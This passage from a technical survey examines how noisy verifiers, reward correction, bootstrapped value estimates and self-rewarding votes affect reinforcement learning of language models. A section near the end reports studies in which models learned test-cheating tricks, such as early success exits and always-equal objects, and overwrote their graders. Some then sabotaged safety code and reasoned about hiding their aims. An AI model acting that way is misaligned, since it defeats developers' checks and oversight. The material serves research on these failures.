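The experiment was too short to show whether noisy and clean training eventually reach the same accuracy. Rad and colleagues leave this open. The derivation also has several assumptions that real training can break:

- Error rates are the same for all correct answers and for all wrong answers.
- The model sometimes answers correctly at the start, since training cannot reinforce an answer that never appears.
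- Updates are small and use fresh answers, and the equation describes their average effect. Real groups are small, so the share of wrong answers fluctuates around the predicted path.
- The model learns each question separately, whereas in a real network learning on one question affects the others.

### What an average J hides

The first assumption is the most important. To illustrate what can happen without it, suppose that half of a model's answers are correct and the checker accepts 80% of those. Another 49.9% are ordinary wrong answers, of which the checker accepts 10%. The last 0.1% are a type of wrong answer that the checker always accepts. The overall false positive rate is about 10%, so J starts near 0.70.

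In plain *replicator dynamics*, a model from the study of natural selection, the share of each type grows at a rate equal to its average reward minus the average for all types. The rare type's reward is 0.2 higher than that of the correct answers, so the ratio of its share to theirs grows by a factor of e^(0.2t) after t units of time. It starts 500 times rarer, so the two shares are equal after ln 500 / 0.2, or about 31 units.

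| Time | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Rare wrong | J | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 96.6% | 2.9% | 0.5% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 98.5% | 0.1% | 1.5% | −0.15 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 90.2% | 0.0% | 9.8% | −0.20 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 50% | 0% | 50% | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 2.2% | 0% | 97.8% | −0.20 | 1.00 |

Accuracy peaks at 98.7% after about 8 units, exactly when J reaches zero, and then falls. The threshold at J = 0 always holds, but J falls during training because training removes the wrong answers that the checker can catch and leaves the ones it cannot. The average reward rises throughout, so anyone who measured J before training and then watched only the reward would miss the fall in accuracy.

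The 31 units do not correspond to a number of training steps. Rad and colleagues show that plain replicator dynamics describe a version of the algorithm that penalises the size of each update. In basic GRPO, a type's growth also depends on how common it already is, so the rare type in this example would at first grow about 850 times more slowly. An answer with a probability of 0.1% also appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight. A rare error confined to one question might therefore never take over in practice. The danger is greater if the same trick works on many questions, because a network can learn it as a general habit.

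### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested tricks of this sort. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In each run, their checker was exact apart from one deliberate fault, so they could measure true accuracy throughout.

Random errors and consistent false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format, for example, the model stopped using the format and then learned normally. Consistent false positives did more damage. When the checker accepted answers that were close to correct, it was accepting almost every answer by about step 50. Accuracy stopped improving because the reward no longer distinguished correct answers from near misses.

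Other faulty checkers accepted any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and still did mostly sound arithmetic, but its accuracy levelled off too early. When the word was "python", the model wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a sound checker.

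The model could learn to exploit this checker even though it accepted every correct answer, because training reinforces methods as well as individual answers. Careful arithmetic earned a reward only when the result was right, while the fake program earned one every time. The damage depended on how much more reward the trigger word brought and on how often the untrained model used it. When the checker accepted the trigger only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

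The checker's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how training would turn out. Egashira and colleagues found that accuracy could collapse when the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, but only plateaued when it accepted them on both sides, even though its error rate was then strictly higher.

Checkers with natural faults can produce the same results. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a language model judge tended to accept the opening phrases of an explanation, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. The change became permanent within about 170 steps. Both failures resemble the overoptimisation of learned reward models, except that the reward here was a yes or no.

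Some false positives are almost harmless. One study trained a model on programming problems with weak tests that accepted some wrong programs. Training reward was 8.37 points higher than with stronger tests, but accuracy on other problems differed by only 0.20. Weak tests of this kind don't give the model a trick that works on every problem.

J can also change because the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker with no reference answers that caught 68% of the wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones, giving false positive rates of 32% and 83%. The comparison used different models rather than one model during training, so it shows that the risk exists but not how quickly it develops.

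### The dispute over tolerance to noise

Several studies have reported that training works well even with very unreliable rewards. Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained a model on reference answers that were all supposed to be wrong, and its accuracy on MATH-500 was within 5% of that from clean training.

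Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined the data that Shao and colleagues used. Of 20 supposedly wrong reference answers, 8 were correct. Some were for problems with several valid answers, and the software failed to recognise others because they were in a different format. Zhu and Kang then used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to every problem, compared them with the "wrong" references and checked samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems with references that were actually wrong.

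Training on this set gave 9.0% lower accuracy on MATH-500 than training on clean data, and 8.5% to 10.0% lower accuracy on two groups of competition problems. It was no better than rewarding every answer that put its result in the required format. Training with random numbers as reference answers made the model worse than it was before training.

Unlike random noise, a wrong reference makes the checker reject every correct answer and accept one particular wrong answer, so J cannot be positive for that question. The wrong references also came from the same model that Zhu and Kang trained, so they were mistakes it already tended to make. The model received 149% more reward on average from the wrong references than from the correct ones, so it was learning to repeat its own errors.

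Correct answers among the "wrong" ones may not fully explain the earlier result. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, accuracy fell by 1.5% when a tenth of the references were wrong and by 9.8% when all were. A straight line between those two points gives a loss of about 8% when 84% are wrong. Shao and colleagues found a loss of less than 5%, so other differences between the experiments may have contributed.

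Zhu and Kang also studied errors that people had made. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found and corrected mistakes in 372 of them. Five models trained on the original examples were between 5.7% and 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. The models had between 32 and 685 billion parameters, so the problem affects large models too.

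Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reached a more favourable conclusion about a different kind of error. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with 16 answers to each. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up in training, they decided at random whether to reverse the test results for all 16 answers.

In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, the average reward late in training was 0.890 without noise, 0.884 when they reversed 20% of groups, 0.870 at 30% and 0.806 at 40%. At 50%, the average was 0.355, below the untrained model's 0.487, although results varied enormously between runs. The paper's title is stronger than the evidence, because there were only 90 validation problems and the true loss at 20% noise could plausibly have been as large as 2.9 percentage points. Plesner and colleagues say their results do not establish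 a general tolerance threshold.

Reversing every score in a group does limited damage because it reverses the update from that group. If the chance of a reversal is 20%, the average update is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the correct one, so it still points in the right direction. The researchers also kept a penalty for answers without a proper block of code, so the model could learn the correct format even at high noise levels.

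Reversing verdicts on individual answers did more harm than reversing them for whole groups at the same rate. With 10% noise, Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.864 when the errors affected single answers and 0.891 when they affected whole groups, compared with 0.900 without noise. Hard questions may partly explain the difference. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, reversing every verdict keeps the rewards equal, so the group produces no update. But if each verdict has a 10% chance of reversal, there is a 57% chance that at least one wrong answer passes, and the group then produces a strong update in an arbitrary direction. The single-answer results come from only one or two runs per setting, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

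| Study | Error | Model and task | Result with errors | Clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Rewards flipped for 40% of questions | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.0% | 75.9% |
| Rad and colleagues | 20% false positives, 10% false negatives, at random | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | 18.6% | 20.8% |
| Plesner and colleagues | 20% of groups reversed | Qwen3 8B, Python | 0.884 | 0.890 |
| Plesner and colleagues | 10% of individual answers reversed | Qwen3 8B, Python | 0.864 (peak) | 0.900 (peak) |
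| Zhu and Kang | All reference answers wrong | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 9.0% lower | – |
| Zhu and Kang | Human errors in 62% of examples | Five models, database queries | 5.7–12.1% lower | – |

Most of these results are compatible, since random errors that change from one attempt to the next mostly average out, while a wrong reference pushes training in the same direction every time. The comparisons also depend on how many attempts each model is allowed. With 40% of groups reversed, the Python model solved fewer problems at the first attempt than after clean training, but just as many within 16 attempts. The mathematics model trained on wrong references solved more problems than the untrained model at the first attempt, but fewer when both had several attempts.

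Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 30% of questions, although the average J was 0.4, for which the theory predicts only slower learning. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a fixed amount of training and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and both can lower final accuracy under the theory of Rad and colleagues. It also left out *clipping*, a standard limit on how far each update can change the model, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test. The differences between models are harder to explain, and a tolerance for errors measured on one model may not apply to another.

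Plesner and colleagues' comparison of two language-model judges is closer to realistic conditions. The judges replaced the Python tests and predicted whether each test would pass. Performance peaked at 0.871 for the model trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge and at 0.704 for the one trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, performance then declined while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, so recognising good work did not prevent the decline. Each judge was used in only one training run.

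### Correcting the rewards

If the error rates are known, it seems possible to subtract their effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. The *backward correction* replaces each reward with

corrected reward = (reward − FPR) / J.

Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, so J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. An accepted answer then gets a corrected reward of 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.14. Correct answers average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and wrong ones average 0, just as they would with a perfect checker. But as J approaches zero, the corrected rewards become very large in magnitude. If both error rates are 45%, the rewards are 5.5 and −4.5, which makes individual updates erratic.

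The *forward correction* avoids dividing by J and needs only the false negative rate. It multiplies the update from each accepted answer by the false negative rate, and the update from each rejected answer by that rate minus one. With a rate of 20%, the multipliers are 0.2 and −0.8. The average multiplier is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for correct answers and −J for wrong ones, so training directly lowers only the probability of wrong answers. Since the probabilities of all answers add up to one, this raises the probability of correct answers by the same amount as rewarding them would.

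Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of the rejected answers. Suppose a checker accepts 300 answers and rejects 700, and the model rechecks 70 of the rejected answers and finds 7 correct. At that rate, about 70 of the 700 rejected answers are correct, so the estimated false negative rate is 70 / (300 + 70), or 19%. The method assumes that all 300 accepted answers were correct, which is reasonable for a strict rule-based checker but not for a lenient judge.

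Cai and colleagues report that both corrections brought training close to its performance with clean rewards, and that the forward correction was more stable under heavy noise. The backward correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, and group normalisation undoes any shift or rescaling. Correcting the rewards before normalising them therefore gives exactly the same scores as not correcting them. To avoid this, Cai and colleagues pass the corrected values directly to the update step.

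The corrections also assume that errors are random. But if they are, uncorrected training already moves in the right direction when J is positive, according to Rad and colleagues' theory. Egashira and colleagues therefore describe the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. It can restore the speed of learning but can't be used to identify which verdicts were wrong.

Correction can make a consistent error worse. In the example with the rare type of wrong answer, the backward correction based on the initial error rates gives correct answers an average reward of 1 and the rare type 1.29. This widens the gap between their rewards from 0.20 to 0.29, so in plain replicator dynamics the rare type overtakes the correct answers after about 22 units of time instead of 31.

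Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on mathematics data in which half the references were wrong, and supplied it with the true noise rates. Neither this correction nor four other modified algorithms consistently improved on ordinary GRPO, and all five were 3.1% to 7.3% less accurate than ordinary GRPO trained on clean data. On the database queries, models trained with the correction were 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than models trained on corrected examples.

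A correction based on a single error rate cannot solve this problem because the errors are concentrated in particular questions. It treats a question with a wrong reference the same as one with a correct reference, so it still reinforces the wrong answer. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that errors may depend on content and report that their methods remained effective in their own tests of such errors. The two papers agree on the assumptions behind the mathematics but differ on how far the corrections work beyond random noise. Repairing the references has more direct support, since it improved all five models that Zhu and Kang trained on database queries.

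### When reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without doing what the designers wanted. In the examples so far, accuracy fell on the task itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that reward hacking could also change how a model behaved on tasks the checker never marked. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues published the results in November 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*.

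The researchers started with a pretrained language model and told it about ways to cheat on programming tests, either through extra training documents or through its instructions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing tasks where they knew cheating was possible. One trick ended the test program early with a code that signalled success. Another returned an object that counted as equal to any expected answer.

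The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time its scores rose on tests of sabotage, cooperation with malicious users and reasoning about harmful goals, none of which the training had rewarded. When the researchers gave the model work on a safety project that involved detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear safe while hiding other aims.

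The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training, using reinforcement learning from human feedback on conversations. Afterwards, the model behaved well in similar conversations, but the harmful behaviour persisted in some tasks where it acted as an agent. A safety test that used only conversations would have missed this.

Three measures worked better. The first was to prevent the cheating, for example by fixing the tasks or penalising the tricks. The second was to vary the safety training by including agent tasks as well as conversations. In the third, *inoculation prompting*, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its harmful behaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers think that a model may otherwise associate cheating with bad behaviour in general, and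 that permission weakens this association. Inoculation does not repair the reward signal, so the model still fails to learn the programming skills the tests were meant to measure.

The programming tasks were real, which strengthens the result, but the researchers had supplied knowledge of the tricks and selected tasks that allowed them. The study therefore shows that cheating can spread to other behaviour, but does not measure how often this happens in ordinary training.

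Other experiments help show how readily models find such tricks. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Khalifa and colleagues in which models could overwrite the program that tested their answers. Cheating took hold in two of six cases where earlier training had prepared the model for it, and in two of eight cases with reinforcement learning alone. At its peak, it appeared in 80% to 90% of attempts. In a similar experiment by Wu and colleagues, a model's early attempts to cheat failed and became less common, but it later succeeded. It ended up cheating in 99.9% of attempts and solving only 1.2% of problems. Preparation is not always necessary, and a period without cheating does not guarantee that a model will not cheat later.

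## Learners that produce their own reward

A checker is separate from the model it helps to train, so it can stay the same while the model changes. Some learners instead calculate part or all of their training target from their own estimates or answers. The error in the target then changes whenever the learner does. Programs that estimate the long-term value of actions have worked this way since the 1980s, and researchers now train language models on the models' own judgements.

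### Why learned values come out too high

A reinforcement learner often has to act long before any reward arrives. *Q-learning* deals with this by estimating the value of every action in every state, meaning the total reward that will follow if the learner takes that action and then acts as well as possible. Later rewards count for less. The algorithm multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is a number below 1. After each action, the learner moves its estimate towards a target:

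target = reward + γ × (highest estimated value in the next state).

The last term comes from the learner itself. Researchers call this use of one estimate to train another *bootstrapping*.

The highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high, for the same reason the top-scoring candidate in a search usually has an inflated score. Suppose m actions have the same true value and their estimates have independent errors, spread evenly between −1 and 1. The highest estimate then exceeds the true value by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, as van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) prove in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*. The excess is 0.33 with two actions and 0.82 with ten.

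Bootstrapping passes this excess to earlier states. In a game with ten actions in every state, no rewards and γ = 0.99, every true value is 0, but the highest estimate one step before the end averages 0.82. Two steps before the end, every target is therefore too high by 0.99 × 0.82 = 0.81, and taking the highest of ten new noisy estimates adds another 0.82, for a total of 1.63. The overstatement reaches 7.8 ten steps before the end and 52 a hundred steps before it. Discounting keeps it below 82 however long the game lasts.

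A learner that only evaluated a fixed policy would take no maximum, so the errors would average zero at every distance from the end. The example also assumes that the errors stay the same size. A learner that stored each value separately could average away some of the errors with more experience, but a neural network may keep making errors of its own.

Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that values are usually overstated by different amounts in different states, so bootstrapping spreads false information about which states are better. In the imaginary game, a learner might refuse a real reward of 5 for stopping because playing on for ten more steps appears to be worth 7.8. Overstating every value by the same amount would do no harm, because the ranking of actions would stay the same.

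Even errors that are not random can make the maximum estimate too high. In one demonstration, van Hasselt and colleagues fitted a curve to each action's exact values at a few sample points. The curves were wrong between the points, in different places for different actions, so the highest curve was almost always above the true value. They also proved that if all the actions in a state have the same true value and some estimates are wrong, the maximum is too high even when the errors add up to zero.

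### Choosing with one estimate and evaluating with another

*Double Q-learning*, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates and trains them on different experiences. One set chooses the action it rates highest, and the other supplies that action's value. As with a second measurement of a search's winner, the error in this value is independent of the error that influenced the choice, so the average overstatement disappears in the imaginary game.

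The method can instead underestimate. On average, the second set gives the true value of whichever action the first set chose, and that cannot exceed the value of the best action. If the best action is worth 1, the alternative is worth 0 and the first set chooses wrongly a quarter of the time, the target averages 0.75. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) notes that the method tends to underestimate slightly for this reason. Another approach, *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020), keeps several estimates of each action's value and uses the lowest, which counteracts the overestimation caused by taking the maximum.

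Van Hasselt and colleagues applied the idea to DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning that had learned to play Atari video games from the screen. DQN already kept an older copy of its network to calculate targets. In *Double DQN*, the current network chooses the action and the older copy evaluates it. Because the copy comes from the same network, the two share some errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) says Double DQN only partly reduces the bias.

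The original DQN overestimated its own results in all 49 games tested. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores dropped as its value estimates began to climb steeply. Double DQN raised the median score across the games from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%. It raised the Road Runner score from 233% to 617% but lowered the Centipede score from 63% to 21%. Overestimation did not always harm performance, since DQN played Pong optimally despite overestimating slightly.

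### Two worst-case bounds

The simplest worst case concerns a fixed policy. If every reward is wrong by at most ε, the policy's calculated value is wrong by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, this is 100ε. The policy behaves exactly as before, so only the estimate of its value suffers.

*Approximate value iteration* is a learner that recalculates the values of all states in rounds. Each round calculates new values from the old ones and makes an error of at most ε in any state. The learner then chooses the actions that look best. Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, give the standard limit on how much true value this can cost in the long run, compared with the best policy:

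2γε/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, this is 19,800ε. The square arises because errors accumulate twice. First, the errors from successive rounds can add up to Δ = ε/(1 − γ) in the values. A bad action may then be overvalued by γΔ and the best action undervalued by γΔ, so a single choice can lose 2γΔ. Second, a policy that repeats such choices forever loses 2γΔ/(1 − γ).

The fixed-policy bound limits the mistake in the estimate caused by an error ε in the rewards, whereas the value-iteration bound limits the true reward lost when each round of calculation has an error ε. The factor of 198 between them therefore does not mean that learning makes the same error 198 times worse.

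A closer comparison is value iteration that makes the same error in every round. The error then acts like a fixed error in the rewards, and a short derivation shows that the loss is at most 2γε/(1 − γ), or 198ε at γ = 0.99. The remaining factor of 100 arises only when the error changes from round to round.

Scherrer and Lesner show that such errors can reach the full bound. In their example, the states form a row. The learner can move one place towards the start without penalty, or stay where it is and incur a penalty, so it should always move. In round k, the calculation makes state k look worse by ε and state k + 1 look better by ε. The errors move along the row at the same speed as the false values they create, so the false values keep growing. Eventually, staying in one state looks as good as moving, although the penalty for staying there is nearly 198ε per step. A learner that stays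 there forever loses nearly 19,800ε.

Ordinary learners rarely come close to this bound. To reach it, errors would have to be as large as possible in every round and fall in exactly the wrong places. Scherrer and Lesner note that people commonly regard the bound as conservative in practice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.005.

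Scherrer and Lesner also found a way to lower the bound without reducing the errors. The learner cycles through its last several policies instead of using only the latest. In the example, each policy is wrong about a different state, so the next policy in the cycle moves the learner out of the state that the previous one got wrong.

| Method | What ε measures | What the bound limits | Bound | With γ = 0.99 |
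|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | Error in each reward | Error in the estimated value | ε/(1 − γ) | 100ε |
| Value iteration, same error every round | Error in each round | Loss of true value | 2γε/(1 − γ) | 198ε |
| Value iteration, changing errors | Error in each round | Loss of true value | 2γε/(1 − γ)² | 19,800ε |
| The same, cycling through the last 100 policies | Error in each round | Loss of true value | 2γε/((1 − γ)(1 − γ¹⁰⁰)) | About 312ε |

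All four bounds are finite because γ shrinks old errors on each pass, as the multiplier of 0.9 did in the stable one-parameter loop. But they take ε as given, so they cannot rule out further growth if a neural network's errors grow along with its value estimates.

### Language models that vote on their own answers

In *self-rewarding* training, a language model answers questions that have no reference answers, and the reward comes from its own judgement, its confidence or the agreement among its answers. Unlabelled questions are easy to obtain, so this could greatly extend training. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a process that runs without continuous human supervision and in which each round builds on and amplifies earlier results. EURISKO, an early program of this general kind, modified its own problem-solving rules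 in the 1980s. It depended heavily on its user to remove unproductive changes, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

One common reward is a *majority vote*. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1. Suppose that the model gives the correct answer with probability 0.4 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.6. The chance that at least three of five answers are correct is

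10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32.

The vote is therefore less reliable than a single answer, and adding more votes makes it worse. A majority vote over 15 answers is correct 21% of the time, and one over 101 answers about 2% of the time.

| Chance that one answer is correct | Chance that a majority of five is correct |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 32% |
| 0.3 | 16% |
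| 0.2 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 1% |

A static model that used the same vote would stay at 32%. A model that trains on the vote usually moves down the table, because each wrong majority makes the wrong answer more common and the next vote less reliable. A model that starts at 0.6 usually moves up. The vote's J, the measure used for external checkers, is 1 when the majority is right and −1 when it is wrong, and the model's own answers determine the majority.

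Majority voting can select the correct answer with less than half the votes if the model's mistakes are scattered. For example, if the model gives the correct answer with probability 0.4 and each of six wrong answers with probability 0.1, the correct answer will usually win. Majority voting is therefore most dangerous on questions where the model tends to make one particular mistake.

Training a model on the majority vote among its own answers can raise average accuracy while making it stop producing some correct answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two possible answers each, and gives the correct answer with a probability of 0.6 on 60 of them and 0.4 on the other 40. If training makes the model always give its more likely answer, average accuracy rises from 52% to 60%. But the share of questions it would answer correctly at least once in eight attempts falls from about 99%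 to 60%.

### The self-confirming loop

In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured these effects in mathematics training. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and about 17,000 problems. Each method used 16 answers per problem, and they tested the resulting models on six sets of competition and other mathematics problems.

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | Success within eight attempts |
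|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The model judges its answers | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Share of answers that agree | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| The model's confidence (INTUITOR) | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| Co-rewarding, an agreement-based method | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| RLER, the proposed remedy | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Correct reference answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

Self-judging roughly halved the model's accuracy. The other methods raised average accuracy, but every self-produced reward lowered the chance of success within eight attempts, much as in the example of the 100 questions. Only rewards based on the correct reference answers improved both measures.

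Rewarding each answer by the share of answers that agree with it, instead of by majority vote, can make the rewards less wrong without changing which answer is favoured. If 60% of a group gives the same wrong answer and 40% is correct, a majority vote gets every reward wrong by 1. The softer rule gives the wrong answers 0.6 and the correct ones 0.4, so every reward is wrong by 0.6, but the wrong answer still ranks higher. When the group contains only two different answers, both rules produce exactly the same scores once the rewards are normalised, so the softer rule can make a difference only when there are three or more.

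To separate the causes, Tan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on synthetic arithmetic, where they knew the correct rewards and could corrupt them deliberately. More errors in the rewards slowed learning and eventually caused collapse. For the same total error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward correct ones. Tying the rewards more closely to the model's own predictions strengthened good updates when the majority answer was right and bad updates when it was wrong.

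Their remedy, *reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards* (RLER), trains two versions of the model on different parts of the data. Each generates eight answers to a question, and the rewards depend on all 16. When the two models agree with high confidence, the reward is close to a majority vote. When their confidence is lower, the reward moves towards the softer rule, and the update uses fewer of the majority's answers. After training, the researchers merge the two models into one.

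RLER scored 2.2 percentage points above the best earlier self-rewarding method and 1.4 points below training on correct answers. Tan and colleagues report these as relative differences of 6.2% and 3.6%. Removing the ensemble reduced performance the most in their tests of individual components.

The answer selection seems less discriminating than the paper suggests. It kept an average of 12.0 of the 16 answers when the combined majority was right and 11.3 when it was wrong. But it did lower the reward error in the wrong-majority cases from 65.5% to 50.5%. A second model can expose a mistake only if it does not make the same one, and two versions of one model may still share many confident errors.

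### A proof that a poor start can stop mattering

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a more optimistic result in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. In their version, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. In each round, the model writes pairs of answers, and the update favours the one to which it already assigns the higher probability, with a penalty for moving away from the previous model.

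Fu and colleagues measure the quality of the starting model by κ₀, the average over all questions of one divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. A model that gives its top answer a probability of 0.5 on every question has a κ₀ of 2, and one that spreads its probability almost evenly over 1,000 answers has a κ₀ of nearly 1,000. They count a question as a failure if the probability of the model's top answer is at most 1 − δ. In the hardest cases, the failure rate after a single round is at least on the order of √(κ₀/n), where n is the number of training examples. A very uncertain model may therefore need more data than a single round provides.

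Repeated rounds help. After T rounds, the failure rate is at most on the order of

(1/(gδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)].

Here g is the smallest gap in log-probability between the model's top answer and the runner-up, and c is the lowest probability it gives to a top answer, both taken over all questions and rounds. Only the last term depends on the starting model, and it shrinks exponentially. With n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, for example, each further round divides it by about 3.3.

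In this proof, "failure" means that the model has low confidence in its own top answer, whether that answer is right or wrong, so the result does not contradict the self-confirming loop.

The earlier example shows the difference. The model again gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and the correct one with probability 0.4, and we assume it updates on plentiful data. At one strength of the penalty, each round squares the ratio between the two probabilities, so the probability of the wrong answer rises from 0.60 to 0.69, 0.84, 0.96 and 0.998 over four rounds. By the proof's standard, the model has overcome its uncertain start. The theorem requires a weaker penalty, which would make this probability rise faster.

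Tan and colleagues would measure the same four rounds as a loss of almost all accuracy on that question. Their table is also consistent with the theorem. The confidence-based reward, the closest to the one in the proof, improved average accuracy but lowered success within eight attempts, as happens when a model becomes more confident in answers it already preferred and those are right more often than wrong. The growing confidence that Fu and colleagues prove is useful if the starting model's top answers are mostly right and harmful if they are mostly wrong.

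Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds make the model consistent with itself and do not fit it to any outside preference. They still describe the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

The proof also relies on the restrictive assumptions that the set of possible models contains the ideal result of each update and that g and c stay above zero throughout. The results cover finite sets of models and a simple linear class, and Fu and colleagues leave full language models to future work.

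The definition of c also weakens the main claim. Since c covers the starting model too, κ₀ is at most 1/c. The vanishing term is therefore never larger than the permanent term 1/√c, so losing it can at most halve the bound. The decay would matter more if c covered only later rounds, but the theorem would then assume that an uncertain model becomes more confident, which is part of what it is meant to explain.

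### When bias from model-labelled data stays bounded

Self-produced training data does less damage if fresh human data keeps arriving. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) studies a model that labels some of its successors' training examples. For example, some people tag their photographs by hand, others let a model do it, and developers later collect all the photographs to train a new version.

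Suppose that m human-labelled and k model-labelled examples arrive between versions. Taori and Hashimoto call a learning method *uniformly faithful* if the bias of its output always stays within δ of the bias of its training data, on average. They prove that the model's bias then never differs from that of the human labels by more than

δ × (m + k)/m.

Averaging the bias over human and model examples gives the same limit. Let B be the bias of the accumulated data relative to human labels. Human examples contribute no bias and model examples contribute B + δ, so in the long run B = (B + δ) × k/(m + k). This gives B = δk/m, and the model's bias is δ higher. The limit is therefore 2δ if half the new labels come from the model, 5δ if 80% do, and 20δ if 95% do.

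The human labels counteract the bias. If they stop arriving, m is zero and the limit on the bias becomes infinite. The more detailed form of the theorem shows that the possible bias then grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the dataset's size, but without an upper limit. Most self-rewarding training described above uses no outside labels after it starts, so this theorem sets no fixed limit on its bias.

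How a model chooses its labels strongly affects δ. Taori and Hashimoto imagine identical-looking photographs of healthcare workers, two-thirds of whom are nurses and one-third doctors. A model that always chooses the more likely label tags every new photograph "nurse". If it labels as many photographs as the dataset already contains, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that picks labels at random in the original proportions keeps the share at 67%. Only 56% of its labels are correct, compared with 67% for the first model, but it does not distort later training data. Training on majority votes has the same weakness as always choosing the more likely label.

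The researchers tested the bound in three settings. In an image-classification task where half the pictures showed dogs, 90 rounds raised the share of "dog" predictions by only 0.8 percentage points when 80% of the labels came from the model, and by 0.3 points when 50% did. Overall accuracy improved by 1.6% and 2.4% respectively, because the dataset kept growing.

A task of identifying people's gender in photographs was less stable. For activities in which 70% of the people in the data were women, the first model already predicted women 90% of the time, so δ was about 20 percentage points and the bound was above 100% from an early stage. After 16 rounds, the share predicted to be women reached 97% when the model supplied 80% of the labels and 95% when it supplied 50%. Most of the increase from 70% therefore came from the first round of training, before any feedback.

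For text, Taori and Hashimoto compared two ways of generating sentences with GPT-2, a small language model. *Nucleus sampling* picks words at random from the more likely options, while *beam search* looks for the most likely sequence. The average number of quotation marks, which they used as a sign of repetitive text, was 0.1 in the human data. Over repeated rounds, it rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The beam search result exceeded the estimated bound. They had expected this might happen, because beam search does not reproduce the proportions in the model's training data.

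Deliberately overfitting the beam-search model made its output resemble the training data more closely, and the final number of quotation marks fell to 0.8. But its coherence score fell from 0.35 to 0.26, and the rate at which it repeated memorised text rose from 11% to 25%.

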